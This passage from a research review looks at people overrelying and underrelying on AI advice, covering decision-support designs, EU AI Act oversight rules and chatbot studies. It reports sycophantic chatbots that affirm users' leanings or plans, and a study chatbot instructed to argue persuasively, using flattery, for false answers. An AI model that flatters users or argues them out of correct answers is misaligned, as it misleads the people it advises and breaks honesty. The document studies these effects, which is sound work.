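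A loan officer using such a system would not see a prediction. If she leaned towards refusing an applicant, she could ask for the evidence for and against refusal and learn that he had a low income but had never missed a payment. She could then ask the same about approving him. Miller bases the design on research into how experts decide. They first use intuition to narrow down the options, then look for evidence about each one, and good experts also look for evidence against the option they favour. He recommends the design for important decisions that people make rarely enough to have time to weigh the evidence this way.

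Miller argues that the design reduces both errors because there is no recommendation to follow blindly or to dismiss. This is plausible for overreliance, although people could still count the reasons on each side and treat the longer list as the answer. The argument is weaker for underreliance. An officer who ignores strong evidence of default makes the same mistake as one who rejects a correct prediction of default, although researchers could not calculate the first officer's RAIR because she received no recommendation.

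The design also withholds how much weight the AI has learned to give each fact. That information is useful when the AI is right about 80% of applicants, because people often weigh facts worse than a simple formula does. An officer who sees only the separate facts has to weigh them herself. If she is overconfident, she may ask only for evidence about the option she already prefers. Miller's paper is a proposal and contains no experiment on these questions.

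Two experiments offer limited evidence on Miller's idea, because neither let people choose which option to explore, which is central to it. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, showing evidence for both answers did not significantly improve accuracy. The adaptive recommendation sometimes showed people an explanation without an answer. When the system rated them as more likely to be right than the AI, and the AI was also right, they did worse than people who could see the AI's answer.

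### Letting people adjust the output

In experiments published in 2018, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Participants who could adjust the forecasts were also more accurate than those who had to accept them unchanged.

Limiting how far people can change the AI's estimate also limits the damage from overconfidence. Suppose the bank lends whenever the estimated chance of repayment is above 50%, and the officer may move the AI's estimate by up to ten points. She can turn an estimate of 55% into a refusal, but not one of 85%. If the AI is well calibrated, refusing 100 applicants with estimates of 55% would reduce the number of right decisions from 55 to 45. Without the limit, she could also refuse 100 applicants with estimates of 85%, which would reduce the number from 85 to 15.

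The same limit would stop her when she has the best reason to intervene. If she has read that an applicant's employer is closing, she may be right to cut an estimate of 85% to 30%. The bank could allow larger changes when an officer records a fact that the AI didn't have. It would then need to check whether these facts predicted default, because an overconfident officer could describe a hunch as new information.

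Letting people adjust the AI's output may work best against algorithm aversion and a wish for control, but it doesn't correct the officer's opinion of her own judgment. If she can make unlimited changes, she may agree to use the AI and then alter its output until it matches her first answer.

### What European law requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

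Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its abilities and limits, and to disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

Neither article mentions underreliance, though the phrase "use it appropriately" could cover it, and information about accuracy may help an officer who underrates the AI. The Act names only overreliance, and an officer who repeatedly overrules good advice is using a power that Article 14 requires her to have. A bank that wants to detect underreliance therefore has to measure it on its own initiative.

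The two articles do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems without changing the text of either article. The articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Credit assessment is in the first group, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A private bank whose system is in use before 2 December 2027 will have to comply only if the system's design later changes significantly.

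### The designs compared

The table sets out what each design does to the two errors, based on experiments where they exist.

| Design | What the user sees or does | Accepting wrong advice | Rejecting right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on confidence | Practises with correct answers and comments on her confidence | No significant change | Fell, perhaps because first answers improved |
| Considering the opposite | Names reasons against her answer before rating her confidence | Not tested with AI, could rise if she doubts right answers | Not tested with AI, should fall if she is overconfident |
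| Betting | Stakes coins on each answer | Not tested with AI | Not tested with AI, and calibration did not improve |
| Cognitive forcing | Requests the advice, waits for it or answers first | Fell on one of two measures | Probably rose by about five points |
| Answering first, tested separately | Records an answer, then sees the advice | Rose in Spillner and colleagues' experiment | Not reported, a large rise is unlikely |
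| More time when the AI is unsure | Sees the advice at once and has longer to decide | Fell when the AI was unsure | Unclear, overall accuracy was about the same |
| Direct display | Sees her own and the AI's estimated chance of being right | Fell, but could be chance | No significant change |
| Adaptive order | Answers first only when she is likelier to be right | Fell | No significant change |
| Adaptive recommendation | Sees no answer when she is likelier to be right | Fell | Rose when the AI was right but unsure |
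| Evidence for and against | Explores each option without a recommendation | Should fall, no direct test | Could continue as neglect of good evidence |
| Adjustable output | Changes the AI's forecast, perhaps within a limit | Could rise as people use the AI more | Should fall, especially with a tight limit |

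## Conversational assistants and the user's own opinion

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI's answer didn't depend on what the person thought, but a chatbot's answer can. If the loan officer types "I'd refuse him, he's new to the bank. What do you think?", the chatbot has her opinion before it produces its answer. It can then reply fluently, give more reasons whenever she asks, and drop its objection if she disagrees.

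Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with users or flatter them. It could leave an overconfident choice uncorrected by removing the disagreement that would have made the officer reconsider. In her batch of 100 applications, the AI was right and she was wrong on 25, and she accepted ten of those corrections. If a chatbot that knew her opinion agreed with her in 40% of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed, it would object to only 15 of those 25 mistakes, and at her usual rate she would correct six. She would also give up slightly fewer right answers, because the chatbot would wrongly disagree with her less often. Overall, she would get about 70 right instead of 73.

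Her RAIR would not show the loss. RAIR excludes the ten cases where the chatbot endorsed her mistake, because its advice was wrong, and she still switches in 6 of the other 15 (40%). To detect the problem, researchers have to compare the chatbot's advice with what it recommends when it doesn't know the user's opinion.

In their donation experiment, Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to split £97 between a participant and a malaria charity. It gave the charity everything in all 20 attempts. In conversations with participants, it suggested donating only £36.70 on average, almost the same as human advisers did (£35.90). Maier and colleagues think the model had adapted to the users' views. It affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

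### Thirty decisions with a sycophantic chatbot

If sycophancy protects people's first choices, chatting with an assistant should leave those choices unchanged or make them more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,510 people and 30 tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings and estimating a tax bill. Each participant did ten tasks and said which way they were leaning on each, such as towards sending the stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount".

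In about a third of the tasks, participants then decided without a chat. In the others, they first talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes, starting with a ready-made message that stated their leaning. Half of these chats used an ordinary chatbot, and half used one instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning. The researchers measured the gap, in standard deviations (SD), between the final decisions of people with opposite leanings.

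| | No chat | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | n/a | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between people with opposite leanings | 1.03 SD | 0.81 SD | 1.00 SD |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by about a fifth, even though it was sycophantic. The more sycophantic one left the gap about as wide as it would have been without a chat. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that chatting would push people further apart.

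The most likely reason is that even a sycophantic chatbot gives people information. More than a third of the ordinary chatbot's arguments opposed the user's leaning, and people moved more when it raised more opposing arguments or more facts. Chatting also made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved away from their leaning more than others did.

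The ordinary chatbot seems typical of current models. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, and all gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot, and there was no trend towards more sycophancy after 2024. Participants also rated the more sycophantic version as slightly less useful, so companies may gain little from making their models more flattering.

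These results count against the idea that a chatbot's agreement usually locks people into their first choice. They are weaker evidence about overconfident people, because participants reported which way they leaned but not how sure they were. Confident people might not have moved even if the average participant did. Many of the tasks, such as deciding how much to give a stranger, also had no correct answer, so moving closer to another person's choice did not mean correcting a mistake.

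### Whether chatbots make people surer of themselves

After talking to the ordinary chatbot, participants in the 30-task experiment were more confident that they had made the best decision, but Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that they became surer of the side they had first leaned towards. Participants may have become more confident because they had learned something, since they also became more accurate on the tasks with correct answers.

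The experiment provides little evidence about more extreme flattery or more personal subjects. Conlon and Schwardmann cite Cheng and colleagues, who found that people who talked to a deliberately sycophantic AI were less willing to repair a past conflict than people who talked to one designed to avoid sycophancy. They also cite Rathje and colleagues, who found that standard models did not change political attitudes, though models made explicitly sycophantic or the opposite sometimes did. Quarrels and political opinions have no correct answer that could be used to measure overconfidence.

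In a second event-planning experiment, with 300 people, Colombatto and colleagues tested whether advice makes people surer of their own ability. Each person planned four events, and a randomly chosen half of the participants received advice from GPT-4 on the second and third. The advice was a fixed text, so it could not respond to their opinions.

Colombatto and colleagues conclude that advice raises self-confidence, but their results are more mixed. After planning, people with and without advice were equally confident in themselves on average. People with low initial confidence ended up slightly more confident with advice than without it, while people with high initial confidence ended up slightly less confident. This pattern was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). Advice also had no detectable effect on how confident people felt before planning the fourth event alone. If the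 pattern is real, advice would help an overconfident person only slightly and briefly.

### Quiz teams with two AI advisers

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors among experienced quiz players. In two tournaments, 23 players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16. On one type of question, a team first agreed on its own answer. It then read suggestions from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. The AIs had no access to the team's answer, so their suggestions could not be sycophantic.

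Teams were right 43% of the time at first and 82% after seeing the AIs' suggestions. When a team was wrong and an AI had the right answer, the team kept its own answer in 3.9% of cases. When a team was right at first, it switched to a wrong suggestion in 1.7% of cases.

Confident teams accounted for about 30 of the 39 cases of missed help, although they made up less than a fifth of all cases. They kept their wrong answer in 16.9% of 178 cases, while unsure teams did so in 1.1% of 820. This pattern is close to what overconfidence should produce, but Gor and colleagues observed confidence and did not vary it.

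The results also suggest how a sycophantic adviser could affect teams. In 31 cases, one AI agreed with the team's wrong answer while the other had the right one, and the team kept its wrong answer in 20 of them (64.5%). When neither AI shared the mistake, teams kept it only 2.0% of the time. An AI that agreed with teams because it knew their opinion would support wrong answers more often. Even when neither AI agreed with them, confident teams missed 8.3% of the chances to be helped, compared with 0.7% for unsure teams.

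The low overall rates depend partly on how the researchers counted. A team that switched from one wrong answer to another did not count as missing help. The 1.7% also includes many cases where at least one AI supported the team's right answer, which gave the team little reason to switch. When neither AI supported a right answer, teams gave it up in 8 of 62 cases (12.9%). Underreliance led to more mistakes overall, as teams missed help in 39 cases and were misled in 11. But when no AI agreed with the team, teams were misled at a higher rate than they missed help.

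### Chatbots that argue for wrong answers

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible, even if it was false, instead of giving way to the user. Students first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, logic, probability and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with the chatbot.

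The first conversation is the most useful for comparing how often students rejected good advice and accepted bad advice, because they had not yet learned how reliable the chatbot was. It concerned one of the questions they had been surest about. When the chatbot disagreed with them, they switched answers 84% of the time if it was right and 57% of the time if it was wrong, so they missed 16% of useful corrections but gave up more than half of the right answers it disputed. They responded to whether the chatbot's argument was true, but much less than they needed to.

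In a later experiment with 420 students, Jones and colleagues tested whether conversation itself made the difference. The last question was one each student had answered correctly with high confidence (95% on average). Some students had a conversation with a chatbot that argued for the wrong answer, and others saw only a one-line hint naming that answer.

| How the AI gave its wrong answer | Share of students who gave up their right answer |
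|---|---|
| Conversation | 42% |
| One-line hint | 17% |

Students learned to distrust a chatbot only when they found out the correct answers. The chatbot argued for wrong answers in four conversations. After that, it talked 21% of students out of a right answer if they had seen the correct answer each time, and 48% if they had not. Most people who consult a chatbot are like the second group, because they rarely find out soon afterwards whether it was right.

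Flattery was the tactic most closely correlated with the chatbot's success, so it may help to overturn a user's answer as well as protect it. The 30-task experiment found no sign of this, since supportive arguments did not make people more receptive to opposing ones, but that result is also a correlation.

Marcoccia and colleagues found that people almost never declined to answer film questions once they had access to AI. They also tested whether money would make people more willing to say "I don't know". In one experiment, participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and could decline at no cost. Without AI, they declined 41% of the questions and got 27% right. With AI, they declined 8% and got 16% right. On these averages, people lost about half a cent per question without AI and six cents with it.

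The payments did make people ask for advice less often and answer more accurately than people who had AI but no money at stake. In another experiment, when the advice appeared automatically and no money was at stake, the share of questions people declined to answer still fell from 35% to 1%, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to consult the AI.

### An assistant that sometimes declines to advise

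A chatbot can also say "I don't know", or decline to advise for some other reason. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects people's use of the chatbot's other advice. The 455 participants made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or an investment. For each decision, they gave an answer, read the AI's advice and could then change their answer. Each decision had two good options, and the advice was always to choose one of them.

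For half of the participants, the AI advised on every decision. The other half read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two of the middle decisions they saw only "No advice available". The researchers picked these two decisions at random, so the advice was no more accurate than in the first group. They then compared how often each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

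| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The top row shows the roughly 30% of people who rated their financial skills highest. They accepted more advice from an AI that sometimes declined. Everyone else accepted less, but that drop was not statistically significant. The effect depended on how skilled people thought they were, not on how accurate their first answers were.

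Among self-rated experts, having the AI sometimes decline to advise seems to have prevented a loss of interest in its advice more than it increased interest. When their first answer was wrong, the share who took the AI's advice fell from 57% early on to 41% later if it always advised, but was 61% early on and 67% later if it sometimes declined. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that evaluating advice on every decision tires people who already have firm opinions. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined, but the researchers estimate that this accounted for only about two percentage points of the extra acceptance.

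There was no sign that the missing advice made people less sure of themselves. If the result holds up, an assistant could therefore reduce underreliance without first correcting overconfidence. But the groups differed in more than the amount of advice they received. On two of the middle decisions, the AI recommended the other good option even to people in the comparison group who had already chosen well, which may have irritated them. The researchers found no evidence that these disagreements explained the result, but they had only 115 self-rated experts to test this with.

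### Which error is larger

The studies reach different conclusions about whether people reject or accept too much of an AI's advice. They also differ in almost everything that could affect their results, though all but the film study recorded participants' first answers.

| Study | Users and task | Accuracy of the advice | Missed help | Misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gor and colleagues | Quiz experts answering quiz questions | Right about 59% of the time | 3.9% | 1.7% |
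| Jones and colleagues, first conversation | Students answering science and logic questions | Right or wrong by design | 16% | 57% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Online participants recalling film details | Almost always wrong | Almost impossible | Unknown, but accuracy without payments fell from 27.5% to 9.2% |
| Wolczynski and colleagues, later decisions with constant advice | Self-rated experts making financial decisions | Always right | 59% | Impossible |

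The accuracy of the AI explains much of the contrast between the last two rows, because people can reject good advice or accept bad advice only when the AI gives that kind of advice. The film study, whose AI was wrong on purpose, was not designed to show which error is more common. The financial study shows only that people who think highly of their own skills can reject a lot of good advice.

Knowledge seems to explain part of the difference between the quiz players and the students. When confident quiz teams were wrong, they missed help about as often as confident students did (16.9% and 16%). The two groups differed much more when they were right. Confident teams gave up a right answer in 5 of 56 cases (9%) where neither AI supported it, while students gave theirs up 57% of the time. A quiz player who is sure of a right answer can often remember why it is right. The students got 49% of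 the original questions right, about the rate expected from guessing, so many of their right answers may have been lucky guesses, with few good reasons behind them to weigh against the chatbot's.

The chatbot's behaviour probably mattered too. The students faced one adviser told to win the argument, while the quiz players read short suggestions and could discuss them with teammates. The hint experiment supports this explanation: students randomly assigned to a conversation were more than twice as likely to give up a right answer. Most assistants aren't told to argue for falsehoods, so 57% is probably too high for ordinary use.

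Whether people had to answer first explains less. People may have adopted the AI's wrong answers about films more easily because they hadn't first given their own. But the students and the self-rated experts both answered first, and the students still followed bad advice while the self-rated experts rejected good advice. None of these studies randomly varied whether people answered first, so they can't show how much it matters when the adviser is a chatbot.
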